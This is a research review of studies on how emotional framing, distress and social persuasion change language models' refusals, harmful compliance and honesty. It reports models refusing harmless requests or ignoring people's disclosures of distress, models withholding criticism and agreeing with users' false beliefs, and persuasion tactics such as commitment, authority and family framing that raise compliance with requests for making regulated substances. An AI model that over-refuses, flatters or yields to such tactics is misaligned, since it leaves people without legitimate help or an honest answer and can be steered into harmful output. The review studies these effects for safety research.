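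Over-refusal on Qwen3-8B rose from 5.73% to 22.92%, or from 8 refusals to 27 among 128 harmless requests. On Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 18.23% to 21.35%, or from 22 refusals to 25. The percentages give equal weight to three sources of requests of different sizes, so they differ slightly from these counts divided by 128. Llama's three extra refusals could easily be chance, so only Qwen showed a clear effect. After a distressed opening, Qwen helped with one of 128 harmful requests and Llama with none.

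The starting refusal rates are high because many of the requests come from XSTest and OR-Bench, two collections of harmless requests that look harmful. Models would probably refuse a question about a rental deposit far less often, whether or not the user expressed distress.

In one example, Qwen wrote a fictional story about a character who uses heroin when the request followed a calm opening. After an anxious opening, it refused and recommended a healthcare professional or a support group. Some caution is understandable there, since an anxious person who brings up heroin might be at risk. Llama's refusal in another example is harder to justify. After a calm opening, it gave advice on constructing a story that resembles a deception, but after a distressed one, it refused and suggested a mental health professional.

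### When sympathy counts as refusal

Miao and colleagues define over-refusal as the lack of a substantive answer, but their main figures come from a keyword rule. The rule counts a reply as a refusal if it begins with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", or if it is short and has such a phrase near the start. A reply to a distressed message might naturally begin "I'm sorry you're feeling this way" and then answer in full, but the rule would still count it as a refusal.

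The team also sorted the replies to requests expressing distress by whether they answered the question. The table shows these results and those of another test, in which Qwen3-8B rewrote each request to express the distress throughout instead of only at the start. After the rewriting, 124 harmless requests remained usable.

| Model | Position of the distress | Answered | Sympathy without an answer | Refused |
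|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opening sentence | 98 | 5 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Woven into the request | 83 | 34 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Opening sentence | 110 | 10 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Woven into the request | 86 | 36 | 2 |

When requests opened with distress, the keyword rule counted 27 refusals by Qwen, but only 18 replies lacked a substantive answer. Qwen therefore left at most 14% of these requests unanswered, so the true rise in refusals must be smaller than the reported 17 points. Distress may still have made Qwen refuse more often, but the size of the effect is unclear because the team did not sort the replies to calm requests in the same way.

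When the distress was woven into the requests, outright refusals became rare, but each model still left nearly a third of the requests unanswered, mostly because it offered only sympathy. These versions are closer to how upset people write, so over-refusal in real use could be worse than the main experiment suggests. However, the test had no calm requests rewritten in the same way for comparison. The rewriting may also have made some of the questions hard to find, leaving the models with little to offer except sympathy.

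People who use chatbots for mental health support describe similar failures. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a user who had been thinking about ritual uses of a prayer recalled the chatbot suddenly replying that it could not break curses. The user would have preferred it to ask what they meant before refusing.

### Reversing the shift inside the model

Miao and colleagues also measured whether distress moves a model's internal state towards refusal. They recorded its activations just before the first word of the reply. Using calm requests, they trained a simple classifier to tell the ones the model went on to refuse from the ones it answered. The classifier's weights give a refusal direction, *w*. For each pair of requests the team calculated

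Δ*q* = *w* · (*h*<sub>distressed</sub> − *h*<sub>calm</sub>) / σ

Here *h* is the activation, and σ is the standard deviation of calm requests along *w*. A Δ*q* of 1 would mean distress had moved a request one standard deviation towards refusal.

The average shift for harmless requests was 0.16 on Llama and 0.21 on Qwen, while for harmful requests it was close to zero (−0.04 and +0.01). This pattern fits the idea that distress makes models more hesitant about harmless requests, but the shifts are small. They are also similar in the two models, even though the reported rise in refusals was more than five times as large on Qwen. Movement along this one direction therefore explains little of the difference in refusals between the models.

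Refusal may involve several directions, so the team next used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features. They kept the 32 features closest to the refusal direction and measured the average change distress caused in them. They then steered the model by subtracting that average change while it processed new distressed requests.

At its natural strength, this steering removed 0.5 points of the 3.1-point rise on Llama, or one request. On Qwen, it removed 4.2 points of the 17.2-point rise, about a quarter. An equally large change built from random features removed 1.6 points on Qwen, so the part of the effect specific to refusal is smaller than 4.2 points.

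For their main results, the team subtracted the change at 20 times its natural size on Llama and 10 times on Qwen. Over-refusal then fell to 7.29% on both models. They caution that these amplified effects don't show how much of the refusal the change caused at its natural size. On Llama, the same steering also cut refusals of calm requests from 18.23% to 4.17%, so it seems to weaken refusal in general rather than reverse an effect of distress.

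On Qwen, the steering barely changed responses to calm requests, but the model helped with four of the 128 distressed harmful requests instead of one, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.0% to 61.5%. Users also benefited less than the drop in refusals suggests. Refusals detected by keyword fell by 17, from 27 to 10, but substantive answers rose by only nine, from 110 to 119, so some of the drop must have come from replies that lost their apologetic opening.

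An obvious alternative is to remove the emotion from a request before answering it. The team tested this by having each model restate the request in neutral language and then answer the restatement. This lowered Qwen's over-refusal to 3.64% but raised its harmful compliance to 7.81%. The calm versions of the same harmful requests had produced no harmful answers, so the restating probably caused the increase, since it can make a harmful request sound milder than it was.

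### Nine opening sentences on SORRY-Bench

Users also pressure models without describing their own distress. An informal experiment with SORRY-Bench, a collection of 440 unsafe requests, compared nine openings of one or two sentences with no opening. It covered six open models, two each from the GPT-OSS, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and repeated the test 16 times. The table shows the relative change in harmful compliance for six of the openings.

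| Opening | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt ("It would really let me down") | −40.7% | −15.2% | −13.7% |
| Urgency | −34.2% | −18.6% | −2.5% |
| Threat to end the session | −34.0% | −13.1% | −36.3% |
| Flattery | −33.4% | −13.9% | −14.9% |
| Advice to take a deep breath | −27.6% | +5.7% | −9.2% |
| Instruction to answer as an expert | −30.0% | +18.5% | +40.5% |

All four emotional openings at the top of the table lowered harmful compliance in every model family. Only the unemotional instruction to answer as an expert reliably increased it overall. This pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if emotional pressure wore down refusals.

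These figures aren't evidence that guilt or urgency makes models safer, though. All nine openings, including the advice to breathe, lowered harmful compliance on the GPT-OSS models by 28% to 41%. Any added sentence may have this effect on those models, perhaps because it makes the request look staged, and the experiment had no neutral opening to test this. The changes are also relative, and without starting rates we can't tell how many harmful answers they represent. Finally, the larger GPT-OSS model judged all the answers, including its own.

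### Whose distress, where it appears and what the user wants

In these three experiments, emotional text raised harmful compliance by about one percentage point, left it near zero or lowered it. Sample size explains part of the disagreement. A one-point rise across only 128 harmful requests would be about one extra harmful answer, which is what Miao and colleagues found on Qwen. Their result is compatible with the rise that *FreakOut-LLM* detected with many more trials.

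The choice of requests matters too. Both experiments included Llama-3.1-8B. With neutral text, it gave harmful answers to 6.44% of the AdvBench requests, or about eight in every 128. Miao and colleagues recorded none with 128 requests from other collections and a different classifier. These choices seem to have changed Llama's measured rate by more than stress did (2.25 points).

The experiments also differ in who appears distressed. In *FreakOut-LLM*, the frightening scene is in the system prompt and the user then makes a plain request. A first-person scene there is more like a role for the model to play, and nothing suggests that the user is upset. When the anxiety is in the user's message, it may indicate a vulnerable person, and the refusals that recommend professional help fit that reading. The SORRY-Bench openings push the model to comply without expressing distress about the user's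 life. Developers train models to resist manipulation, so such pressure could make a harmful request look more suspicious.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because position, length and content all changed together, from a scene of about 200 tokens in the system prompt to one sentence in a user's message. An experiment could separate these factors by putting the same distressed text in both positions, before both harmful and harmless requests. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that safety training contains mostly neutral contexts and doesn't carry over well to emotional ones. If so, adding emotional contexts to the training should shrink the effect.

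Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, used a speech program to read the 520 AdvBench requests in neutral, angry, disgusted, fearful, happy and sad voices, changing the emotion but not the words. They played the recordings to ten models that accept audio. Compared with a neutral voice, a fearful one raised the rate of unsafe answers on five models, lowered it on four and left one unchanged. MiniCPM-o-2.6 stood out, with 3.27% unsafe answers to a neutral voice, 8.01% to angry voices and 16.92% to the angriest. On SALMONN 7B, the neutral voice had the highest rate of the six, at 34.23%. Fear in a user's voice thus has no consistent effect on harmful compliance, although a particular model can be sensitive to a particular emotion.

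Deliberate attacks that use emotion are a separate case. *Say It Differently* (2025) found that rewriting harmful requests in certain emotional styles substantially raised compliance across sixteen models.

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models real social media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, with no separate request to answer. Across three collections of posts, Phi-4-mini refused or failed to engage in 21% to 28% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 9.5% to 19% and GPT-4o-mini in 3% to 7%. Most of the other models were near zero. These results show that some models turn away people in serious distress who have asked for nothing harmful. They don't measure the effect of emotion, because the study had no calm versions of the posts for comparison.

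These refusals seem to share a mechanism with refusals of harmful requests. Goel and colleagues found a refusal direction by comparing ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm. The direction also predicted which disclosures Phi-4-mini and Llama would refuse. In a sample chosen to contain many refusals, removing it from Llama cut refusals of Reddit posts from 34.0% to 0.3%. But the share of replies with at least one flagged problem, such as ignoring the disclosure or giving inaccurate information, rose from 48.2% to 71.9%.

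Instructions written with clinicians worked better than removing the refusal direction. They covered how to acknowledge the disclosure, check for immediate danger and help the person find support. Flagged problems fell significantly in 22 of 24 combinations of model and collection, and the models that had refused most often also refused less. Part of the improvement may come from overlap between the instructions and the scoring, since the instructions call for an acknowledgement and the LLM judge marks down replies without one. The study did not measure whether the replies helped anyone.

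## Controlled trials of flattery and other social persuasion

The SORRY-Bench experiment did not compare flattery and guilt with a neutral opening. A much larger trial, reported in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, PNAS, May 2026), gave every persuasive prompt a matched control. It tested seven principles that psychologists use to explain why people say yes. Robert Cialdini, whose book *Influence* sets out these principles, is a co-author.

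According to Cialdini, people tend to help those they like, return favours and side with members of their own group (he calls this unity). They also tend to defer to experts, want things more when they are scarce, copy others and stay consistent with what they have already done.

### Seven pairs of prompts

The team tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason in writing before they answered. Every conversation included a question about how to make one of six regulated substances. For each of the seven principles, the team wrote a persuasive prompt and a control version. They ran each combination of model, substance, principle and version 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations (3 × 6 × 7 × 2 × 500).

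Newer models often hedge, so an LLM judge scored each answer as a refusal, partial compliance (some relevant information without the key details) or full compliance. According to *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), the published rates count partial answers as compliance. Part of any rise in compliance could therefore come from vague answers replacing refusals.

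Two people also scored a sample of the answers (70 conversations, according to Dolan), and their scores correlated with the judge's at about 0.73, where 1 would be perfect. With a sample that small, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.8. A judge that was always too lenient could still correlate well with the human scores, though that matters less for comparisons than for absolute rates.

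Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%, an odds ratio of 1.93. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the authors work, slightly overstates this by reporting that persuasion more than doubled the odds. The table gives the average rates for each principle. Its second column is based on the example prompts the team published.

| Principle | What the persuasive prompt changes | Control | Persuasive | Difference in points |
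|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | Praises the model's explanations instead of only mentioning earlier discussions | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user wrote out notes for the model by hand instead of photographing them | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Unity | The model plays a student whose sister asks the question, not a stranger | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Authority | Marie Curie asks the question, not a stranger | 25% | 35% | 10 |
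| Scarcity | The system is about to restart | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | Adds that students commonly look into the question | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Commitment | The model has already answered an easier, related question | 47% | 83% | 36 |

Only liking, which here means flattery, is strictly emotional framing. Reciprocity and unity appeal to a relationship. The other four rely on expertise, time, custom or the model's own earlier answer, and express little feeling.

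Commitment had by far the largest effect, so it is worth checking how much of the average depends on it. With the rounded rates in the table, the average rise for all seven principles is

(7 + 7 + 22 + 10 + 9 + 19 + 36) / 7 = 110 / 7 = 15.7 points

Without commitment, the other six principles have an average effect of 12.3 percentage points, so most of the effect remains. The three emotional or relational principles average 12 points, but most of that comes from unity. Flattery adds 7 points, or about 70 extra answers per thousand questions, with an odds ratio of 1.5.

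The effects behind these averages varied widely between models and substances. For one substance, replacing the stranger with a sister raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%, Knowledge at Wharton reports. But compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant.

### Why the 2025 pilot found a larger effect

The same group had run a pilot a year earlier, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025). It tested the seven principles in 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. The user asked the model either to call them a jerk or to explain how to make a regulated substance. The principles raised compliance from 33% to 72%, and news reports still quote these figures.

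In the pilot's flattery condition, the user told the model that it was very impressive compared with other language models. In the control, the user said the same about humans compared with other animals. Flattery raised the rate of insults from 28.3% to 49.6%, but made no difference to the substance question, which the model answered 99.9% of the time even after the control. Commitment almost always worked. Asked directly, the model called the user a jerk 18.8% of the time, but it always did so after first calling them a bozo.

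Meincke and colleagues give two reasons why the later effect is smaller. The pilot used a smaller model that did not reason before answering, and it included an easier request, the insult. The second reason doesn't fit the pilot's results, since persuasion raised compliance by 39 points on the insult and 38 on the substance question.

The size of the effect depended on the requests. With three other insults and two other substances, the average rise in compliance on GPT-4o mini shrank to 28 points. It was smaller still on the larger GPT-4o. Of 49 combinations of principle and request, GPT-4o always complied with the control prompt in 12 and never complied with either version in 10. In the remaining 27, compliance rose from 23% to 33%, which is a rise of at most 6 points across all 49. Neither model reasons before answering, so a model can be harder to persuade than GPT-4o mini without that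 step. The 2026 trial can't show how much reasoning helps, because all three models had it switched on.

Newer models also detect some of the tactics. During testing, their written reasoning sometimes included remarks such as "The user is trying to butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when a model detects a tactic, it does the opposite and "compliance rates plummet". They therefore made some of the pressure less obvious for the newer models.

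The team measured the 16 points with wordings it had adapted to the models, so cruder flattery might have less effect or even backfire. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that researchers disclose the prompts they tried and abandoned, because keeping only the ones that work can make an effect look larger than it is.

### Asking plainly

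Judging by the published example, the control prompt for commitment is just the question with nothing before it. The models answered it in 47% of conversations, more often than they answered the flattering prompt (26%), the reciprocity prompt (31%), the authority prompt (35%) or the unity prompt (45%). Every prompt was tested on the same models and asked about the same substances. The six persuasive prompts other than commitment average 46%, about the same as the plain question.

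The matched comparisons still show that models complied more often when a sister asked than when a stranger did. But some of the controls probably lower compliance. In two of them, a stranger walks up to a student and asks how to make a regulated substance, which is suspicious, and the compliance rates are low, at 23% and 25%. Replacing the stranger with a sister may raise compliance as much by removing a reason for suspicion as by adding a reason for loyalty.

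Wording that the team did not intend as persuasion seems to matter more than the persuasion does. The seven control rates ranged from 19% to 57%, a 38-point spread that is more than twice the average effect. In the pilot, they ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% on the substance question. The plain question had the lowest rate, and the flattery control, which praised humans in general and then asked for a favour, had the highest.

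The baseline may also explain why flattery lowered harmful compliance in the SORRY-Bench experiment. In the Wharton trial, the flattering prompt also did worse than the plain question and looked effective only when compared with a control of similar length. The flattering prompt also cast the model as a student, so the role itself may have lowered compliance there.

Jordan (2026) found in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* that the choice of baseline can even reverse a result. Across nine models, answering a harmless question first made the models less likely to answer a mildly controversial one, by 17.8 points on average. Jordan compared another persuasion technique with asking the question directly. Using the harmless warm-up as the baseline instead would have changed the conclusion for five of the nine models.

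### Borderline questions and single wordings

Meincke and colleagues chose their six substances from US government lists of controlled drugs and regulated chemicals. They sorted the candidates by type, tested each one without persuasion, and drew one of each type from a band in which models sometimes complied and sometimes refused. This is a sensible way to detect an effect, since a compliance rate of 0% or 100% may leave nothing to measure. However, it means the 16-point effect applies to borderline questions, not to harmful requests in general.

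If persuasion multiplied the odds of compliance by 1.93 for every request, a 1% compliance rate would rise to only about 1.9%. But the multiplier may not be constant. In the pilot, commitment raised GPT-4o mini's compliance on the substance question from 0.7% to 100%, while persuasion never got an answer from GPT-4o in ten combinations. It is still unclear from these two studies how persuasion affects the requests that models refuse most firmly, which matter most for safety.

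A second limit is that each principle is tested with only one pair of wordings, in which only the substance changes. As with the five stressful texts in *FreakOut-LLM*, many repetitions don't make up for few wordings. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) treats repeated answers as draws from one model's range of possible outputs, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends judging sample size by the number of distinct prompts or similar independent units.

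The two ways of counting give very different margins of error. If all 126,000 conversations were independent, the average rise of 16 points would be accurate to within about half a point. If the seven differences in the table are instead treated as a sample of seven from the many ways to persuade a model, their standard deviation is 10.7 points, and the 95% interval is

15.7 ± 2.45 × 10.7 / √7, or roughly 6 to 26 points

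The interval excludes zero, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky wording. However, it doesn't firmly establish the effect of any single principle. The 7 points for flattery come from one sentence of mild praise, and another compliment might have a larger or smaller effect. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles by these results. In the pilot, commitment was the most reliable across different requests, but the order of the other six varied.

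### "Parahuman" or sensitive to context?

Meincke and colleagues call the models' susceptibility to persuasion "parahuman", meaning that a model acts as if it had human motives, such as wanting to fit in, without any experience behind them. They attribute this to both stages of training, and in particular to the many passages of human writing in which someone agrees after hearing a compliment or a credential.

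The consistent direction across three companies' models supports this, and so does the reported backlash when a model spots a tactic, since people also resist persuasion they recognise. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found a similar parallel. When two models talked to each other and one had a lower social status, the lower-status one complied more often with unsafe requests, as people tend to. (The requests included some mild ones, such as telling a dirty joke.)

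Meincke and colleagues report that the effects in the pilot were about ten times larger than is typical in social science. Appealing to authority raised GPT-4o mini's compliance on the substance question from 4.7% to 95.2%. Few human experiments would find so large a change from changing the name of the person who vouches for a request.

Jordan's experiment is a harder test because it used door-in-the-face, a well-established human persuasion technique that the Wharton team had not tried. The persuader makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. In the original experiment with people, this raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%.

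Jordan wrote 60 opinion questions, such as which institution of a given type most deserves a particular criticism. Models were either asked the question directly or first given a larger request, which was to rank all such institutions, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller question 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger request. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%.

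All three models from the Wharton trial were tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 became 16.0 points less likely to answer, and the changes for GPT-5 mini (+5.2) and Gemini 3 Flash (−2.2) were not significant. So models that responded to all seven of Cialdini's principles did not respond reliably to an eighth human persuasion technique. Because the questions were fairly harmless, this is weak evidence about safety, but it is still good evidence against a general human-like susceptibility to persuasion.

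Jordan suggests that a model tends to continue the policy of its own previous turn. That would explain why commitment prompts work without assuming that the model wants to appear consistent, since a model that has just answered one technical question would continue by answering the next. On GPT-5 mini, the Wharton team's commitment prompt raised the share of questions not refused from 32.7% to 65.8%. More generally, *Representation Without Control* (2026) cautions that a model can reproduce a human pattern of behaviour through a very different mechanism.

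Another possibility is that some of the persuasive prompts make the question look more legitimate. If students commonly look into something, or a famous scientist asks about it, the person asking is more likely to have a good reason. It is reasonable for a model to take that into account, even though a dishonest user can exploit it.

Other work shows that models do refuse less often when there is a good reason to help. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), users asked for help getting around a rule. Models helped in 4.2% of control cases and in 24.6% of cases where the context made the rule unjust, absurd or illegitimate. When the answer required no dangerous knowledge, the figures were 7.1% and 40.4%.

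Four of the seven principles (authority, social proof, unity and commitment) arguably give the model some information about the asker's purpose, and they raised compliance by 22 points on average. The cues for the other three (praise, handwritten notes and an approaching restart) give almost no such information, and they raised compliance by 7 to 9 points. Context that suggests a legitimate purpose could therefore account for much of the 16-point average, but it doesn't easily explain why a compliment had any effect. This grouping is only suggestive, because it came after the results and rests on one wording per principle.

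Stating a purpose doesn't always work, either. *CyberDualEval* (2026) added a sentence of context to 50 cybersecurity tasks, for instance that the user had a lab assignment or was testing a client's defences. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and a DeepSeek model hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer of the risky tasks, down from 54.5% without context to between 20.8% and 50.6%, depending on the sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky task but helped with fewer of the acceptable ones, down from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%. For that model, an explanation that should have been reassuring seems to have acted as a warning sign, as obvious flattery can.

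## Experiments on honesty when users express feelings

The trials of distress and persuasion counted refusals, but a model can also fail a user by giving a false answer. The main experiment on this problem comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), a paper from the Oxford Internet Institute. The researchers gave five models a friendlier style, then asked the models factual questions, sometimes in messages that also expressed sadness, anger or happiness.

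### Making five models warmer

The team started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound like a close, supportive friend without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-32B, Mistral-Small and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. To measure warmth, they used an older model, GPT-2, to calculate whether a reply was more probable after words such as "My friend said" than after words such as "The stranger said". All five models became warmer on this measure, and human raters agreed.

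The models answered 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA and MedQA, and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o marked an answer correct if any part of it matched the right answer, and wrong only if it endorsed the wrong answer or contradicted the right one. Adding friendly remarks therefore couldn't raise the error rate by itself.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised errors by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the disinformation questions and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.4 points, below the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), breaks the results down by model. Averaged over the four tests, errors rose by 10 points or more in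 only about a third of the combinations of model and message.

### What sadness adds

The sad messages included sentences such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately". In other messages, the user suggested a wrong answer, for example that the capital of France is London. The error rates in the table are percentages calculated from the earlier version's figures, with the five models weighted equally.

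| The user's message | Original models | Warm models | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 18.7 | 25.4 | 6.8 |
| Question and sadness | 19.3 | 30.6 | 11.3 |
| Question and false belief | 23.5 | 32.1 | 8.6 |
| Question, sadness and false belief | 24.2 | 38.9 | 14.7 |

When users expressed sadness, the original models' error rates rose by only 0.6 points, while those of the models trained to be warm rose by 5.2. Ibrahim and colleagues give slightly different figures after adjusting statistically for the test and the language model. With that adjustment, the gap between warm and original models grows from 7.4 points to 11.9 when the user is sad.

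The extra text in the sad messages does not explain this. When the user added an unemotional remark, such as saying they were only curious, the warm models' error rate was 24.6%, slightly lower than with the question alone. The rate was 25.7% with happy messages and 27.6% with angry ones.

The average combines very different results across models, though. Sadness raised errors by about 12 points on the warm versions of Llama-8B and Qwen and by 7 on Llama-70B. Warm GPT-4o made slightly fewer errors with sad users, and warm Mistral made almost 5 points fewer. The effect of sadness is well supported for three of the five models, but not for GPT-4o, the most accurate one.

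Ibrahim and colleagues also report that warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to reinforce a user's false belief. This figure appears to be the relative difference in error rates when the user suggests a wrong answer, so it includes questions that the warm models would have got wrong anyway. In the table, adding a false belief to a plain question raised errors by 4.9 points on the original models and 6.7 on the warm ones. Across all types of message in the earlier version, false beliefs widened the gap in errors between warm and original models by an estimated 3.4 points, from 7.6 to 11.0. Warmth training made the models more sycophantic, but most of the gap was present even when the user stated no false belief.

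### Honesty fell while refusals held

The training hardly changed how often the models refused harmful requests. On AdvBench, GPT-4o refused 98.7% of requests before the training and 98.5% after it. Llama-70B changed the most, from 95.4% to 93.5%, a drop small enough to be chance. Mistral-Small refused only about half the requests both before and after. A developer who tested only refusals would have concluded that the warm models were as safe as the originals.

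The training data may partly explain why training affected honesty and refusals differently. Ibrahim and colleagues included refusals as one of six equally common types of conversation so that the models would not unlearn them. The data therefore contained many friendly refusals, but it may have contained far fewer friendly corrections of a user's mistakes. The team suggests adding such corrections as a possible remedy.

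The refusal test used requests with no feelings added, so it can't show whether a warm model would refuse a harmful request from a sad user as reliably as the original model would.

The warm versions did not consistently refuse ordinary questions more or less often than the originals. Across the four factual tests, Llama-70B's refusals fell from 902 in the original version to 208 in the warm one, while Mistral-Small's rose from 177 to 559. The accuracy figures leave out most of these refusals, so part of Llama-70B's apparent loss of accuracy could come from the warm version attempting questions that the original avoided. This can't explain Mistral-Small's loss, because its warm version refused more often.

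### Is warmth the cause?

Extra training can damage a model regardless of the style of the data. To check for this, the team trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be brief, direct and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions. Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions rose from 78.3% to 85.4%.

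This is good evidence that the style of the replies mattered for those three models. But the team did not train cold versions of Llama-8B or Mistral-Small, and Mistral had the largest loss on plain questions (15.1 points).

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added another control by training Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 on conversations from the same source, leaving ChatGPT's replies unchanged. Average accuracy across the three models on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA fell from 65.7% to 59.3%. It fell to 59.8% when the models were trained on warm replies instead, so warmth did not add to the loss.

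The two results are compatible. Shi and colleagues used 15,870 conversations, almost ten times as many as the Oxford team, and the extra training could do enough general damage to hide an effect of tone. In the Oxford experiment, cold training did little damage, so training on the conversations can't by itself explain why the warm versions of the same models got worse.

Shi and colleagues conclude that warmth is not the root cause, but another of their experiments suggests that it still affects honesty. They trained the same three models on 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the test tasks. In one version, every reply was warm. In another, the tone matched the task, such as firm when the user was wrong and warm when the user wanted emotional support. They then tested the models on MASK, which measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as true. The always-warm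 versions scored 23, 9 and 13 points lower than the models without this training. With matched tone, the changes were −8, +20 and −6 points. The test used only 125 questions, so each figure is imprecise, but all three models scored lower with constant warmth than with matched tone.

### Criticism that models keep to themselves

The original models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and newer models resist plain false claims better. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) cites a benchmark of 22 models in which advanced models followed an authoritative false claim on at most 11% of questions, while an older model did so on 80%.

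Results differ for matters of judgement. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Seven models, none with added warmth training, first judged each post as someone else's story, then received it as the user's own.

The models found fault in 58% to 94% of posts when they judged a stranger. When they addressed the user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7% of its criticisms, GPT-5 withheld 40.6% and Llama 3.3-70B withheld 46.3%. The opposite change was rare (4.0% for Llama and none for Claude), so random variation between answers can't explain the pattern.

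Some of this may be tact rather than dishonesty, because only the first prompt explicitly asked for an evaluation. The effect of emotion is easier to interpret, since the post and the task stay the same and only the user's background changes. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash about the user's emotional state raised its sycophancy by 17 to 25 percentage points. Across the models, loneliness and distress had the largest effects. The models often stopped giving a verdict rather than saying that the user was right.

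This seems to conflict with the 0.6-point effect of sadness on the original models in the Oxford study. The type of question probably explains the difference. Someone who asks for the capital of France will notice if the answer is missing, whereas a model can respond to a personal story at length without mentioning that the user did something wrong.

### Joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity

Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, compared how four emotions in prompts affect accuracy, sycophancy and toxicity. They wrote 17 emotional sentences, rated from 1 (mild) to 10 (extreme), and had GPT-4o mini generate 415 more. In the published examples, "insecurity" means doubt about whether the model can solve the problem, not sadness about the user's own life.

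To measure sycophancy, the team had GPT-4o mini compare its replies with and without the emotional sentence and choose the more positive one. A score of 0.5 means no difference. The table averages these scores over arguments, mathematics and poems.

| Emotion | Accuracy, human sentences | Accuracy, generated sentences | Positivity, human sentences | Positivity, generated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
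| Joy | +1.6 points | +0.8 points | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Encouragement | +2.0 points | +0.5 points | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Anger | −0.1 points | −0.1 points | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Insecurity | 0.0 points | 0.0 points | 0.39 | 0.24 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that positive emotions make answers more accurate but also more sycophantic. The accuracy result is weak because the score without any emotional sentence varied from 89% to 93% between comparisons, more than any emotion changed it.

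The sycophancy result is mixed too. Human-written encouragement made replies slightly less positive, and the biggest change was a drop in positivity when prompts expressed insecurity. A more positive reply also isn't necessarily sycophantic. In their coding study, however, Jagannathan and Mirchandani found more sycophancy with polite prompts.

To test toxicity, the team added the sentences to 8,000 snippets of web text, and the average toxicity score fell by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They describe having GPT-4o mini rate the prompts, not its replies. If so, the score may have fallen only because harmless sentences diluted toxic text.

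GPT-4o mini wrote most of the sentences, answered the questions and judged the results, so any bias it has could affect all three steps. The team ran no significance tests and did not report the main results by emotional intensity, so the experiment can't show whether stronger emotion has a stronger effect. Its findings are best treated as hypotheses to test on other models.

### Polite requests for disinformation

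An older experiment measured a different kind of dishonesty, in which the user asks for the falsehood. *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models* (Vinay, Spitale and colleagues, 2025) tested four OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations. The models had to write social media posts on eleven topics, such as vaccines and climate change, in the voice of a character who spreads disinformation. Each request came in polite, neutral and impolite versions. Two of the researchers fact-checked all 19,800 posts and counted those with at least one false or misleading statement.

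For the two newer models, the team also compared a system prompt that described the model as "a helpful assistant" with one that called it just "an AI assistant". The table shows the share of requests that produced disinformation.

| Model | System prompt | Polite | Neutral | Impolite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | None | 78% | 67% | 59% |
| davinci-003 | None | 90% | 86% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 | AI assistant | 94% | 77% | 28% |
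| GPT-3.5 | Helpful assistant | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | AI assistant | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | Helpful assistant | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-3.5's compliance rate differed by 66 points between polite and impolite prompts, but the difference almost disappeared when the system prompt included the word "helpful". GPT-4 complied so often that politeness could not increase its rate.

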